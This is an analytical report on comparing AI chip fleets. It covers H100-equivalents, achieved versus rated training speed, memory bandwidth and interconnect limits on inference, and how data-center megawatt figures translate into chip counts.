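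MLPerf runs are too short to show much about failures. In round 6.0, Microsoft reached the Llama 3.1 405B target in 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GB200s, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark*. At the interruption rate Meta experienced on twice as many GPUs, most runs of that length would finish uninterrupted.

Early GB200 racks had serious reliability problems. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had yet completed a large-scale training run on them, partly because the copper connections inside kept failing. They said developers were successfully using only H100s, H200s and Google's TPUs for the largest runs. Even so, each GB200 already counted as 2.53 H100e in fleet totals.

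### Huawei's Ascend chips and the 60% figure

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire reports that DeepSeek researchers found an Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. The 910C is rated at 0.79 H100s, so if that finding is right, the share of its rated speed that it achieves is about three-quarters of the share an H100 achieves (0.60 ÷ 0.79 = 0.76).

It is less clear what the researchers measured. McGuire mentions the result in a discussion of training, without specifying a model, number format or chip count. Press reports in early 2025 described it as a result for inference, which often depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so it may not apply to training. McGuire later restates the finding, saying the H100 is "60 percent better", which would make the 910C worth 0.63 H100s instead of 0.60.

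*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) provides some evidence about training. Huawei reported an MFU of roughly 30% for training its Pangu Ultra model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. At that utilization, a 910C would do 234 trillion useful 16-bit operations per second (0.30 × 780 trillion). That is 0.59 of the 400 trillion Meta got from each H100 in 2024, a ratio close to the DeepSeek figure. But the 910C has no FP8 mode, and an H100 training Llama in FP8 now reaches 822 trillion, which would make the 910C worth only 0.28 H100s. These comparisons are rough because the models differ, and a 910C that could train with INT8 would do better.

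Cunningham's own model, which also allows for failures and communication delays, estimates that a GB300 has eight to ten times the training output of a 910C. The ratio of their 8-bit ratings is about three. For one run, probably on Huawei's older 910B chips, Cunningham assumes the chips made progress during 40% to 75% of the elapsed time. Combined with a 30% MFU, that would mean they achieved 12% to 23% of their rated speed, compared with 36% for the GPUs in Meta's Llama 3 run.

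### Achieved H100-equivalents

An analyst could build these differences into the unit by weighting each chip by its utilization relative to an H100's:

achieved H100e = Σ number of chips × (chip's rating ÷ H100's rating) × (chip's utilization ÷ H100's utilization)

If both MFU figures come from the same model, the ratings cancel, leaving the chip's achieved speed divided by the H100's. The result then doesn't depend on whether the MFU figures used a 16-bit or an 8-bit peak.

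Suppose one owner has 100,000 GB300s and another has 400,000 Ascend 910Cs. By 8-bit ratings, the Ascend owner has more compute, at 316,000 H100e versus 253,000. If each GB300 counts as 3.2 H100s (the Llama 3.1 result) and each 910C as 0.60 (the DeepSeek figure), the GB300 owner has more, at about 322,000 achieved H100e versus 240,000. At 0.28 H100s per 910C, the Ascend owner would have only 112,000.

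The argument for using achieved speed is that it better reflects what a fleet can do. Rated speed overstates the performance of chips with immature software, as the MI300X tests show, and doesn't capture real improvements such as the GB300's lead over the GB200. These differences matter to a buyer choosing between two chips.

The case against it is that the weights don't stay still. Nvidia's results for Qwen3 30B, including those that NVIDIA lists for earlier releases, give three very different values for a GB200 in the same year:

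| Software release | H100, trillion FLOP/s | GB200, trillion FLOP/s | H100s per GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.02 | 118 | 600 | 5.1 |
| 26.02.01 | 208 | 607 | 2.9 |
| 26.06 | 203 | 936 | 4.6 |

In the second release, the H100's speed rose by three-quarters while the GB200's barely changed. The total for 100,000 GB200s would have fallen by more than 200,000 achieved H100e because Nvidia had improved its software for the H100. The weights for Llama 3.1 405B were much steadier, at 2.56 in release 26.02 and 2.59 in 26.06.

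Achieved speed changes just as quickly on other chips and programs. On the H100, software alone raised 16-bit MFU for GPT-3 from 34% to 54% during 2024. AMD reports that the MI355X became 19% faster at fine-tuning a Llama model within seven months. NVIDIA says GB300s trained DeepSeek-V3 1.5 times as fast after six months of software work. In the same announcement, NVIDIA claims a roughly threefold gain over the GB200, but it compares the GB300's 1,648 trillion operations per second with an early GB200 result of 606 trillion. The gain is 28% over the 1,292 trillion that NVIDIA lists for the GB200 in release 26.06.

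The choice of model in a benchmark can favor one chip over another. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B processes attention in blocks 64 numbers wide, while recent TPUs work best with multiples of 256. Without special code, a TPU fills the remaining space with zeros and wastes part of its capacity. Google Cloud argues that a benchmark using this model measures a poor match between model and chip. Google has an interest in that conclusion, but the point is sound. A company that designs its own models for its own chips will probably get more performance from them than a public benchmark suggests.

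Achieved speed also varies by operator. Patel and Nishball found that one of Google's older H100 cloud services had about 10% lower MFU than average for models the size of Llama 70B, and 15% to 20% lower for a mixture-of-experts model. Outsiders can't measure MFU in the private fleets that contribute most to global totals. They would also need separate conversion weights for inference, since SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 GB200 vs H100* found in one comparison that a GB200 serves 11 to 32 times as many tokens per second as an H100.

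Ratings are a better basis for a database that covers many owners and years, because they are public and rarely change. Achieved speeds are more useful for checking particular comparisons, especially between different chip makers. They should be labeled with the model, format, number of chips and software version, and given as a range, since a single weight would overstate their precision. For the 910C in training, that range might be 0.3 to 0.6 H100s. If a ranking holds at both ends of the range, the difference between rated and achieved speed doesn't affect it.

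## What operations per second leave out: memory and interconnect

H100-equivalents compare chips by how fast they calculate, but some AI work depends more on how fast a chip reads its memory or how fast chips exchange data. On such work, a chip with a lower rating can outperform one with a higher rating. The clearest case is Nvidia's H20, which counts as only 0.15 H100e.

### The roofline model

A chip's memory delivers data while its circuits do arithmetic, and the slower of the two sets the pace. The roofline model puts this in one line:

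achievable speed = the lesser of peak throughput and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

"Operations per byte" is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it reads from memory. The achievable speed rises with this number until it reaches the chip's peak throughput, then stays flat. It levels off at peak throughput divided by memory bandwidth, which is about 590 operations per byte for the H100, as given earlier, and 74 for the H20 (296 trillion operations per second ÷ 4.0 trillion bytes per second).

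Below 74 operations per byte, memory bandwidth limits both the H20 and the H100, and the H20 is 19% faster because its bandwidth is 19% higher. The two chips are equally fast at 88 operations per byte. Above 590, the H100 is 6.7 times as fast, which matches the ratio of their rated peak operations per second.

Training is limited by the chip's peak operations per second rather than its memory bandwidth, because the chip applies each parameter it reads to thousands of tokens at once. The same is true of prefill, the stage in which a model processes a user's prompt. With 8-bit parameters, each byte holds one parameter, and each token requires two operations per parameter, so a 1,000-token prompt allows about 2,000 operations per byte.

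In decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer, the model has to produce tokens one at a time because each depends on the one before. With a single user, the chip reads every parameter for each token and performs only two operations with it. At two operations per byte, an H100 reaches 6.7 trillion operations per second, or 0.3% of its rating. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 20 H100s, where the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds and reading the parameters takes 27 milliseconds.

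### A 70-billion-parameter model on three chips

Suppose a model has 70 billion 8-bit parameters, or 70 gigabytes. An H100 needs 20.9 milliseconds to read them all, so it can produce at most 48 tokens per second for one user. The H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds and can produce at most 57.

The H20 is faster only during decode. The H100 can process an 8,000-token prompt in about 0.6 seconds, while the H20 takes about 3.8. The H20 then saves 3.4 milliseconds on each token of the answer, so it finishes first only if the answer is longer than roughly 950 tokens.

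Operators usually group users' conversations into a batch, so that the chip reads each parameter once and applies it to one token from every conversation. A batch of 32 allows 64 operations per byte instead of two. The table shows the roofline limit in tokens per second for the whole batch, assuming conversations are so short that storing them takes almost no memory. It includes the H200, which reads 4.8 trillion bytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*.

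| Conversations in the batch | H20 (0.15 H100e) | H100 (1.0 H100e) | H200 (1.0 H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 | 69 |
| 32 | 1,830 | 1,530 | 2,190 |
| 64 | 2,110 | 3,060 | 4,390 |
| 512 | 2,110 | 14,100 | 14,100 |

The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 conversations, and the H100 overtakes it at 45. At 512 conversations, the H200's extra bandwidth no longer helps, and the chips' relative performance matches their H100e values exactly.

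Larger batches make each user wait longer. In the last row, the H100 gives each user 28 tokens per second instead of 48. Benchmark results for the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack show the same trade-off. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites a result of 48,929 tokens per second with 1,536 simultaneous requests, or 32 per user. A tenth of those users waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests, the same kind of system produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user. If an inference speed is reported without a batch size or a latency target, readers can't tell whether it was measured with many simultaneous requests or only a few.

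### Memory size and the H200

Batches can only grow until memory is full. A model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. For a model built like Llama 3 70B, the cache for an 8,000-token conversation takes about 1.3 gigabytes at 8 bits per value. The chip also has to read this cache for every new token. The figures below are upper limits for a single chip that also holds the model's 70 gigabytes of parameters.

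| Chip | Memory (GB) | 8,000-token conversations that fit | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 7 | about 300 |
| H20 | 96 | 19 | about 800 |
| H200 | 141 | 54 | about 1,840 |

In this example, the H200 is six times as fast as the H100, and even the H20 is much faster than the H100. The H100 is at an unusual disadvantage here because the model's parameters nearly fill its memory. An operator would normally spread the model over the eight chips of a server, which leaves 570 gigabytes for conversations instead of the 10 left on a single chip.

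Ignoring the time chips spend communicating, eight-chip servers could generate about 18,200 tokens per second with H100s, 27,500 with H200s and 14,700 with H20s. The H20 server thus decodes at 81% of the H100 server's speed with 15% of its rated operations per second. The H200 server is about 50% faster than the H100 server, close to the H200's 43% advantage in memory bandwidth. Nvidia claims that the H200 has up to twice the H100's inference performance, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), which attributes the gain on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to the H100's lack of room for the cache.

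### What inference benchmarks show

The roofline gives upper limits, so measured results are a useful check. Version 6.1 of MLPerf Inference, the longest-running industry suite, included the first results for Vera Rubin and an AMD entry with 512 MI355X chips (Schilling, 2026, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*). SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, the successor to its InferenceMAX benchmark, continuously on more than 1,000 chips. In August 2026, *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) added a test that replays real coding-agent sessions, with contexts of up to a million tokens. More than 95% of the input in these sessions is already in the cache, so the results depend much more on memory than those of a benchmark with short, unrelated prompts.

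Another benchmark, AA-AgentPerf, counts how many coding agents a system can serve within set limits on response time. NVIDIA and Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* both report its results. The table lists several benchmark comparisons alongside the ratio of the chips' 8-bit ratings.

| Comparison | Model and latency target | By 8-bit rating, per chip | Measured per chip | Measured per megawatt |
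|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 vs. H200, AgentPerf | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, latency tier 3 | 2.5 | 41 | 24 |
| GB300 vs. H200, AgentX | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.5 | – | up to 15 |
| GB300 vs. H200, AgentX | Kimi K3 | 2.5 | – | up to 80 |
| Rubin vs. GB300, AgentX | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 160 tokens/s per user | 3.5 | – | up to 30 |
| GB300 vs. GB200, InferenceX | GLM 5.3, 135 tokens/s per user | 1.0 | 1.17 | – |

The three AgentX ratios come from NVIDIA, and the GLM figures from SemiAnalysis, which measured 16,586 tokens per second on each GB300 and 14,234 on each GB200.

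Nvidia's "up to" figures apply to the conditions that most favor its newest systems. IFP broke down an earlier claim of this kind, that a GB200 delivers 30 times the inference performance of an H200. A factor of two came from running the GB200 in FP4 and the H200 in FP8, and another factor of 3.5 came from splitting the work among H200s in several eight-chip servers. Without these two factors, the GB200's advantage is 4.3-fold, which matches Nvidia's result for a B200 in FP8 without the large rack. In the original comparison, the GB200's lead fell from 30-fold to fivefold for users who accept four tokens per second.

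Even 4.3 is well above the ratio of the chips' 8-bit ratings, so H100-equivalents seem to understate newer chips on this kind of work. How much they understate them is much less certain. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis tests in which the same GB300 rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per GPU with one serving program and 9,228 with another, both at about 35 tokens per second per user.

The megawatt in that test's per-megawatt figures can't be a data center's full capacity, with servers and cooling included. Wccftech lists 57.5 agents per GB300 and 61,400 per megawatt, which implies 940 watts per chip. The same calculation gives about 540 watts per H200, less than the 700 watts that chip can draw by itself.

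### How many chips can act as one

Models too large for one chip depend on the links between chips. A scale-up domain is a group of chips joined by the fastest links. The table gives the size of several domains, with H100e values calculated from the 8-bit ratings.

| System | Chips in one domain | H100e | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 8 | Any chip to any other at full speed |
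| GB200 or GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 182 | Any chip to any other at full speed |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | about 300 | Any chip to any other at full speed |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | about 4,100 | Several levels of shared links |
| Google TPU7x pod | 9,216 | about 21,500 | Three-dimensional grid |

Each GPU in an NVL72 rack can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others in the rack, but only 100 to GPUs outside it. Epoch AI warns against comparing domains by chip count alone, because in the largest ones the speed between two chips depends on their positions. Huawei gives a one-way speed of 1 terabyte per second for each chip in the SuperPoD, slightly more than Nvidia's 900 gigabytes. But that figure measures how fast a chip can send data into the network, and traffic to a distant chip may pass through several congested links.

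A large interconnect domain helps most with mixture-of-experts models. With more chips, each chip holds fewer experts and can collect tokens for them from more users. It therefore does more operations per byte read from memory, which moves the work up the slope of the roofline, closer to peak FLOP/s.

Memory is probably also why the NVL72's advantage over the H200 is so much larger for Kimi K3 than for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits. An eight-chip H200 server has 1.13 terabytes, so the model has to span at least two servers and use the slower network between them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would fit in one server at 4 bits. An NVL72 rack has enough memory to hold many copies of either model.

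*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GPU in a GB300 NVL72 has about 1.9 times the modeled capacity of one in an eight-GPU B300 server. The two GPUs use the same silicon, so most of that difference comes from the larger number of GPUs linked together in the NVL72. In H100-equivalents, the two GPUs differ by only about 10%.

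#### One cluster or many sites

At a larger scale, location matters too, because the chips in a training run have to combine their results after every step. At the speed Meta reported for Llama 3 405B, a step on 16,384 H100s took about six seconds. If Meta had split those chips between two sites, each site would have had to send the other about 810 gigabytes per step (one 16-bit number for each of 405 billion parameters). Over a 1-terabit-per-second link, the transfer would take 6.5 seconds and could double the length of each step. A 10-terabit-per-second link would cut the transfer to 0.65 seconds. Developers can also exchange results less often, although this may affect how well the model learns.

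A total of one million H100e could mean a single cluster or a hundred sites that could not easily train a model together. McGuire notes that training is easiest with all the chips in one place. The difference matters little for serving users, because each request is separate and needs only enough chips to hold the model. An owner's total H100e is a reasonable guide to how many users it can serve with a given type of chip, but the size of its largest training run depends more on its largest site, or on a few sites with very fast connections.

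### A bandwidth-equivalent unit

Memory bandwidth converts in the same way as arithmetic, with the H100's bandwidth in the denominator:

H100-bandwidth-equivalents = Σ (number of chips × bandwidth per chip) ÷ 3.35 terabytes per second

Epoch AI uses this unit alongside H100e in its analysis of Huawei. Applied to the earlier fleet with 100,000 each of five chips, it gives:

| 100,000 of each chip | Bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | H100e | H100-bandwidth-equivalents |
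|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 3.35 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 8.0 | 253,000 | 239,000 |
| Google TPU7x | 7.4 | 233,000 | 220,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2.9 | 66,000 | 87,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 3.2 | 80,000 | 96,000 |
| Whole fleet | | about 730,000 | about 740,000 |

Counting in bandwidth-equivalents instead of H100e hardly changes the total, because the GB200s and TPUs count for less and the slower chips count for more, by nearly the same amount. Other purchases would make the two totals differ more. Adding 100,000 H20s would add 15,000 H100e but 119,000 bandwidth-equivalents, and replacing the H100s with H200s would add 43,000 bandwidth-equivalents but no H100e.

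IFP estimated that 1.46 million H20s and 3.56 million faster Hopper chips (H100s, H200s and H800s) had been installed worldwide by the end of 2025. The H20s had about 6% of the group's arithmetic capacity but between a quarter and a third of its memory bandwidth, depending on how many of the faster chips were H200s.

Huawei's two versions of the Ascend 950 differ only in memory. Both count as 0.51 H100e by operations per second, but by memory bandwidth the 950PR counts as 0.48 H100e and the 950DT as 1.19. Epoch AI thinks Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill because it could not get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that most AI chips use. If Huawei relied on Chinese-made HBM alone, Nvidia's 2026 output would be almost 200 times Huawei's in operations per second and 71 times Huawei's in memory bandwidth.

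Epoch AI estimated the total memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped worldwide since 2022 at 70 million terabytes per second, the equivalent of about 21 million H100s. It described this total as a rough proxy for the capacity to serve AI models.

### One number or two

Under the roofline model, a chip's speed relative to an H100 lies between its bandwidth-equivalent and its H100e value for any number of operations per byte. An H20 is between 0.15 and 1.19 times as fast as an H100, and a GB200 is between 2.39 and 2.53 times as fast. Publishing both values would let readers see whether the type of work substantially affects a fleet's speed relative to H100s.

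It would also show when one chip is faster at arithmetic but another has more memory bandwidth. The B30A, the Blackwell chip Nvidia proposed for China, has about half a B300's performance, which makes it slightly faster than an H200 at 8-bit arithmetic. But McGuire points out that the H200 has 20% more memory bandwidth. US export rules already limit both quantities for chips such as the H200. Epoch AI cautions that its H100e conversions are most accurate for training, where bandwidth is less often the bottleneck.

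Reporting a second number, such as total memory bandwidth, requires more data. Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, which doesn't affect an H100e total because each counts as one H100e. For its bandwidth total, Epoch AI had to model the shift from the H100 to the H200 with a curve fitted to six public data points. Owners could also quote whichever figure makes them look better, as they already can by choosing which number format to report.

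A more serious objection is that arithmetic and bandwidth ratings together may still miss most of the difference between chips. According to Nexithon Technologies, Li's index rates a GB300 at roughly 25 H100s for agentic inference, but the GB300's arithmetic and bandwidth ratings are both about 2.5 times the H100's. The roofline range compares chips at the same number of operations per byte, so real systems can fall outside it. A rack with more memory and faster links can run larger batches within the same latency limit, so its chips do more operations for each byte they read.

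An index based on a workload captures the effects of memory and interconnect, but its exchange rates depend on the chosen models, context lengths and response times. For similar reasons, EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a benchmark from the University of Edinburgh and Imperial College London, reports cost, speed and accuracy separately instead of giving a single ranking.

Bandwidth-equivalents are still worth publishing for fleets with many H20s, H200s or Ascend 950DTs, since anyone with the chip counts can calculate them. For a fleet of GB200s and TPU7xs, they would be within about 6% of the H100-equivalents based on operations per second, so they would add little. The size of the scale-up domains and of the largest site would be more informative for that fleet.

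## What a megawatt figure includes

A power figure avoids the need to choose a number format or account for memory, but it can be ambiguous in other ways. Two correct figures for the same data center can differ by more than a factor of two if one covers only the chips and the other also covers servers, switches and cooling. A figure may also be a maximum or an average, and it may describe a site that is already running or one that has not been built.

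### From the chip to the grid

The H100's thermal design power (TDP), the most power the chip should draw continuously, is 700 watts. The rest of the server also draws power. The DGX H100, a standard NVIDIA server, combines eight H100s with ordinary processors, memory, storage drives, network cards and fans. It draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per H100.

A large cluster also needs switches between the servers, shared storage and management computers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14% for this equipment, which brings the IT power to about 1,450 watts per H100. Cooling, power losses and lighting add another 20% to 40%. The ratio of a site's total power capacity to its IT power capacity is its peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), so the full calculation is:

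facility power = TDP × server overhead × other IT overhead × peak PUE

For an H100 at a site with a peak PUE of 1.4, this gives 700 × 1.82 × 1.14 × 1.4, or about 2,030 watts. A GPU in a GB200 rack has a higher TDP, up to 1,200 watts according to NVIDIA (2026), but a lower server overhead, which Epoch AI puts at 1.53. Liquid cooling probably explains part of the difference in overhead, because an air-cooled server powers more fans.

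| Layer | Equipment included | Per H100 | Per GB200 GPU | GB200 GPUs per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | The GPU alone | 700 W | 1,200 W | 833,000 |
| Server | Plus processors, memory, network cards, fans | 1,275 W | 1,840 W | 545,000 |
| IT power | Plus switches, storage, management computers | 1,450 W | 2,090 W | 478,000 |
| Facility power, peak PUE 1.2 | Plus cooling, power losses, lighting | 1,740 W | 2,510 W | 398,000 |
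| Facility power, peak PUE 1.4 | The same, with less efficient cooling | 2,030 W | 2,930 W | 341,000 |

"One gigawatt of AI" could therefore mean between 341,000 and 833,000 GB200s, a 2.4-fold range. For H100s the range is 2.9-fold. Companies are unlikely to mean chip power alone when they announce a data center, so the usual uncertainty is whether they mean IT or facility power, which differ by 20% to 40%. But dividing a site's facility power by the TDP on a chip's data sheet overestimates the number of chips by the full factor of 2.4 for GB200s or 2.9 for H100s.

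Sources disagree about the server layer. NVIDIA (2025) gives a GB200 rack's consumption as about 120 kilowatts, while the server maker HPE gives 132 for its version, or about 1,670 and 1,830 watts for each of the 72 GPUs. The disagreement matters less for IT power, because NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* budgets 1.2 megawatts for eight racks with their switches, storage and management computers, or about 2,080 watts per GPU. The equipment outside the racks therefore adds 25% to the lower rack figure or 14% to the higher one.

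The result for the H100 is less certain because Epoch AI derived the 14% from a GB200 design and applies it to every chip. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes an older method that multiplies TDP by 1.82 and then by PUE, with no separate allowance for equipment outside the servers. The older method also uses lower PUEs, because specialized AI facilities in the United States averaged 1.14 in 2023. At that value, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts of facility power, the same as its IT power under the newer method.

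For Colossus's 200,000 chips, the older method gives about 290 megawatts, close to the 300 that Pilz and colleagues estimated. The newer method, with a peak PUE of 1.4, gives about 410 megawatts.

### Peak and average PUE

Most published PUEs are annual averages, calculated by dividing the energy a site uses over a year by the energy its IT equipment uses. Peak PUE instead divides the site's power capacity by the capacity of its IT equipment. The two differ partly because cooling takes the most power on hot days, and the site's electrical supply has to cover those days.

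Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (very large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about a site. It bases the 1.4 on an average of 1.44 for data centers of at least 30 megawatts, from the industry research group Uptime Institute, and on SemiAnalysis' figure of 1.35 for a typical rented facility with Nvidia chips. The Uptime figure is an annual average, so 1.4 may be slightly low for a peak.

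*Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average annual PUE of 1.52 across 644 responses, down from 2.5 in 2007. That average gives a small server room the same weight as a giant campus, and more than a quarter of respondents work in data centers over 15 years old. Weighting each facility by capacity lowers the average to 1.36, according to *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (Uptime Institute, 2026). Google reports 1.09 for its own data centers in 2025.

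| PUE | Type | Sites covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | Annual average | Google's large data centers |
| 1.36 | Annual average, weighted by capacity | Uptime Institute survey |
| 1.45 | Annual average | Respondents' largest data centers |
| 1.52 | Annual average | Uptime Institute survey, every facility counted equally |
| 1.2 | Peak, assumed | Hyperscalers |
| 1.4 | Peak, assumed | Other owners |

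Google's average PUE of 1.09 is a poor guide to peak capacity. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* explains that it averages over twelve months and all seasons, and includes a site only once its operations are stable. That leaves out half-filled buildings, where lighting and other fixed loads serve relatively little computing. If a hyperscaler's site has one gigawatt of facility power, dividing by 1.09 gives 917 megawatts of IT power, while dividing by a peak PUE of 1.2 gives 833. Using the average would overstate the number of chips the site can power by 10%.

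Two sites with identical chips can also need different amounts of facility power because their climates differ. NVIDIA designs its newest cooling systems to supply racks with liquid at 45°C, and outside air can often cool the liquid to that temperature without chillers. Such a system might need additional cooling only in the hottest part of the year in Ireland, but for much of the year in Arizona, where it might also need chillers in the hottest weather.

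### Capacity and draw

A site's draw, the power it uses at a given moment, is usually below its capacity. Epoch AI tracks 96 AI data centers, which had a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power capacity and 19.6 gigawatts of facility power capacity in November 2026. Average consumption at these sites is typically 60% to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Applied to facility capacity, that range implies a combined average draw of roughly 12 to 16 gigawatts. The supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues studied fall within the same range, since their peak power was 1.5 times their average draw, making the average 67% of the peak.

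Capacity is the better match for H100-equivalents, because both describe a maximum. Draw is the right figure for electricity bills and emissions.

Part of the gap exists because operators reserve enough power for each rack's worst case, although the racks rarely all peak at once. NVIDIA defines TDP as a level for planning, not a prediction of what a workload will use. It also offers software that shifts unused power between racks, and claims that a site designed for this approach can hold up to 40% more GPUs with the same total power. That figure is a best case, and training leaves less room for savings than inference does.

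Such methods make megawatts a less reliable guide to the number of chips. At its maximum setting, a Vera Rubin rack needs 227 kilowatts, or about 3,150 watts per GPU. At that rate, 100 megawatts would supply about 31,700 GPUs, even if no power went to cooling, yet Nvidia's specifications put 40,000 in a 100-megawatt site. That site presumably relies on lower power settings, so its chips may be unable to sustain the full rated speed used to calculate H100-equivalents.

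Adding up the capacity of electrical equipment overstates power consumption, because the total includes spares. A DGX H100 server draws at most 10.2 kilowatts but has six 3.3-kilowatt power supplies, which total 19.8 kilowatts. The power supplies in Nvidia's GB200 rack add up to 264 kilowatts, more than twice the rack's consumption.

The circuits that feed the racks have spare capacity too. NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications* recommends feeding a rack of four DGX H100s with at least three circuits, each able to carry half the load. The servers need up to 41 kilowatts, but three circuits of one common type can supply 98.

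### From announcement to operation

Many headline figures describe data centers that don't exist yet. A project usually passes through five stages:

| Stage | What exists | What the gigawatts describe |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A plan, sometimes without a site | The intended final size |
| Contracted | A signed deal for power, buildings or computing | An entitlement, often "up to" a limit and spread over years |
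| Under construction | Cleared land or unfinished buildings | The design capacity |
| Energized | A working power supply | The power available, even if few servers are installed |
| Operating | Running chips | The capacity of the installed equipment |

Announced totals can be implausibly large. The engineering institution IET reports that 140 proposed data centers in the United Kingdom could need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects that some planned data centers worldwide will never open. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that only about a fifth of US projects to power data centers with onsite gas plants had begun clearing land or building.

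The power figure in a contract can be much larger than the capacity already running. Anthropic's April 2026 agreement with Amazon is for up to 5 gigawatts. In November, Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle had 1.04 gigawatts of IT power, the most of any AI data center Epoch AI knew of. At a peak PUE of 1.2, that is about 1.24 gigawatts of facility power. The campus therefore had 21% of the contracted maximum if the 5 gigawatts refer to IT power, or 25% if they refer to facility power. The share already running may be higher because Anthropic probably uses other Amazon sites as well. In April it was using over a million Trainium2 chips, and New Carlisle had only about 714,000 at the end of 2025.

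Even forecasts that use satellite images and permits can predict dates that are too early. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that five sites would probably reach one gigawatt of facility power during 2026. The last column multiplies the IT power that Epoch reported in November 2026 by a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4.

| Site | Forecast month in 2026 | IT power in November | Implied facility power |
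|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle | January | 1,037 MW | 1,240–1,450 MW |
| Colossus 2 | February | 946 MW | 1,140–1,320 MW |
| Microsoft Fayetteville (Fairwater Atlanta) | March, borderline | 636 MW | 760–890 MW |
| Meta Prometheus | May | 473 MW at most | 660 MW at most |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | July | 824 MW | 990–1,150 MW |

The entry for Prometheus is an upper limit because the site was not among the five largest, and the smallest of those had 473 megawatts. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had passed one gigawatt. Abilene probably had too, since its air-cooled chillers usually mean a higher PUE. The Microsoft and Meta sites were still well short of one gigawatt eight and six months, respectively, after their forecast dates.

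A power connection is also weak evidence that chips are running. Data centers often start with a larger grid connection than they need and add servers gradually, according to the IEA. A site's cooling equipment is a better indication of how much computing it can support. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal drone images to work out when a data center has started operating.

Generating capacity can be much larger than the power a data center uses. The IEA calculates that a data center relying on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, so a one-gigawatt site could have a 1.7-gigawatt plant. Google signed contracts for nearly 35 gigawatts of clean energy between 2010 and 2025, but its data centers used 42 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). That is an average draw of 4.8 gigawatts. The contracted figure is the maximum output of wind farms and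 other plants, some of which may not be finished.

### Why companies and governments use power figures

Power is scarce, so a company that has secured a gigawatt has something its competitors can't quickly buy. In the survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 64% of respondents said their management was at least somewhat concerned about power availability. Slow grid connections have led some US developers to build their own gas plants.

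Companies also have to arrange power long before they choose chips. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the first phase of Meta's Hyperion data center to open in January 2028. Utilities and local governments can use a power figure for such a site to plan the grid and issue permits, even if nobody knows which chips the site will contain.

A company may also prefer to report gigawatts because it can do so without disclosing how many chips it has bought, from whom or at what price, and because sites with equal power can differ several-fold in H100-equivalents.

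Power capacity is unusually easy for outsiders to check. Large AI data centers need cooling equipment, backup generators and substations, which usually show up in satellite images. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

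Estimates rarely agree that closely. For OpenAI's Abilene site, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power per building, and Epoch chose 147 megawatts. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch's analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious outdoor fans, so their power can't be estimated from cooling equipment in this way. The capacity of backup generators often matches a site's peak power, but the largest AI sites increasingly have fewer generators.

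Cost per gigawatt also depends on whether the figure counts IT power or facility power. Epoch estimates about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power but typically $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so both figures can describe the same site.

### AI's share of data center electricity

Global data center totals cover much more than AI. The IEA estimates that data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average draw of about 55 gigawatts. Much of that went to conventional servers, which run websites, store files and process business data. The research firm Gartner (2026) gives 447 terawatt-hours for the same year, a difference of 38 terawatt-hours, which is nearly as much as all of Google's data centers used.

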